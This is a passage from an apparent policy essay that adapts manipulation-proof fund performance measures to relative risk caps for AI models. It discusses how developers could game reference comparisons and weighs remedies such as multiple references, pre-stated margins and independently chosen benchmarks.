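William Goetzmann, Jonathan Ingersoll, Matthew Spiegel and Ivo Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures*, set four requirements for a measure that managers can't exploit in this way:

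- It gives each fund a single score.
- The score doesn't depend on the fund's size.
- A manager with no special information can't expect to raise the score by departing from the benchmark, but a manager with real information can.
- The measure is consistent with the way prices form in a market in equilibrium.

Their formula is

*Θ* = 1 / ((1 − *γ*)Δ*t*) × ln[(1/*T*) Σ ((1 + *rₜ*) / (1 + *fₜ*))^(1 − *γ*)]

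where *T* is the number of periods, Δ*t* is the length of each in years, *rₜ* is the fund's return in period *t* and *fₜ* is the safe asset's return. The number *γ* sets how heavily bad periods count. The result is the yearly return above the safe asset that would be just as good if it came without risk.

Suppose the safe asset returns nothing and *γ* is 3. A fund that gains 1% every month for a year scores 11.9%. Another fund gains 2% in each of eleven months and loses 10% in the remaining one, so its average monthly return is also 1%, but it scores 9.7%. The order of the months doesn't affect the score, so a manager gains nothing by changing the fund's risk after a good or bad start.

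Morningstar uses a formula of almost the same form for its star ratings. It then ranks each fund against others in its category, so the result still depends on a reference, but Morningstar assigns the category.

This measure doesn't carry over directly to a risk cap, because it combines risk with reward. A very risky fund can score high if its returns are large enough, but a cap meant to protect the public shouldn't let a developer offset danger with profit. The score can also be zero or negative, so a rule can't sensibly cap its ratio to a reference's score.

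The measure also relies on past returns. If the second fund's bad month hadn't happened yet, its record would show twelve gains of 2% and a score of 23.8%. Goetzmann and colleagues rule out an *expected* gain from manipulation, but a fund can still look good until a bad month comes, and a risk cap has to catch the danger before then.

The choice of benchmark matters too, because *γ* is set so that a manager with no special information scores best by holding the benchmark. The proof also depends on market prices, which make a manager pay for every change in risk, but no market puts a price on an AI model's dangerous abilities.

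A higher return in any period always raises the formula's score, and this property would still be useful for testing AI. METR's time horizon lacked this property, because changing some of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowered the model's result. A regulator could check a measure for such flaws before writing it into a rule.

### Report several comparisons

A developer that reports only one comparison can choose the most flattering one. If it has to report several, readers can see how much the result depends on the reference. The fund with a volatility of 50% would report a ratio of 3.1 against one index and 1.8 against the other, and a supervisor would know to ask which index matched its investments.

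A stricter rule would make the system pass against every reference on the list:

*x* ≤ *k* × min(*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ)

The safest reference, instead of the riskiest, would then set the limit. But a single unsuitable reference could block a good system, so someone other than the developer would need to choose the list carefully.

The comparisons also need equal elicitation and matching safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues explain that traditional risk management separates inherent risk, which exists before any safeguards, from residual risk, which remains afterwards. A developer could make a more dangerous new model look safer by comparing its residual risk with the reference's inherent risk.

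The developer should also state its margin before testing. Suppose a reference scores 60 on a test of dangerous capabilities and the new model scores 58. The model passes if it must score at least 2 points lower, but fails if the margin is 5 points. A developer that sets the margin after seeing the scores can choose one that its model meets.

Extra comparisons cost money. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had 153 participants in two groups, and adding a third group of the same size that used older AI tools would have brought the total to about 230. Extra comparisons also raise the chance of a false alarm. If a safe model has a 5% chance of failing each of five independent comparisons by bad luck, it has a 23% chance of failing at least one.

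OpenAI tried part of this approach with gpt-oss, although with unequal elicitation. Medical researchers running non-inferiority trials already have to state a margin in advance.

AI developers have no agreed list of references. Ziosi and colleagues ask how to measure risk so that results are comparable and also show whether risk is building up across the industry, but they deliberately propose no solution. They class the problem as a failure to apply existing knowledge rather than a lack of scientific agreement, and think developers, outside evaluators, standards bodies and international organisations should work on it. If those groups agreed on even two references, such as the world at a fixed date and the best models now available, readers could compare developers' reports and see whether risk was building up.

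No single remedy deals with every kind of gaming:

| Remedy | Picking a favourable reference | Altering the reference | Exploiting the measurement | Many small increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else chooses the reference | Stops it | Helps, unless the reference is the party's own past | No effect | Helps if the reference stays fixed |
| Absolute cap as well | Limits the gain | Limits the gain | No effect | Stops them at the cap |
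| Reference from others' results | Stops it | Stops it unless the parties collude | No effect | No effect if all rise together |
| Payments that reward honest reports | Not relevant | Stops or reduces exaggeration | No effect | No effect |
| Measure that resists manipulation | No effect | No effect | Reduces it | No effect |
| Several references, tested equally | Exposes it | Exposes it if other references are unaffected | Reduces it | Exposes them if one reference has a fixed date |
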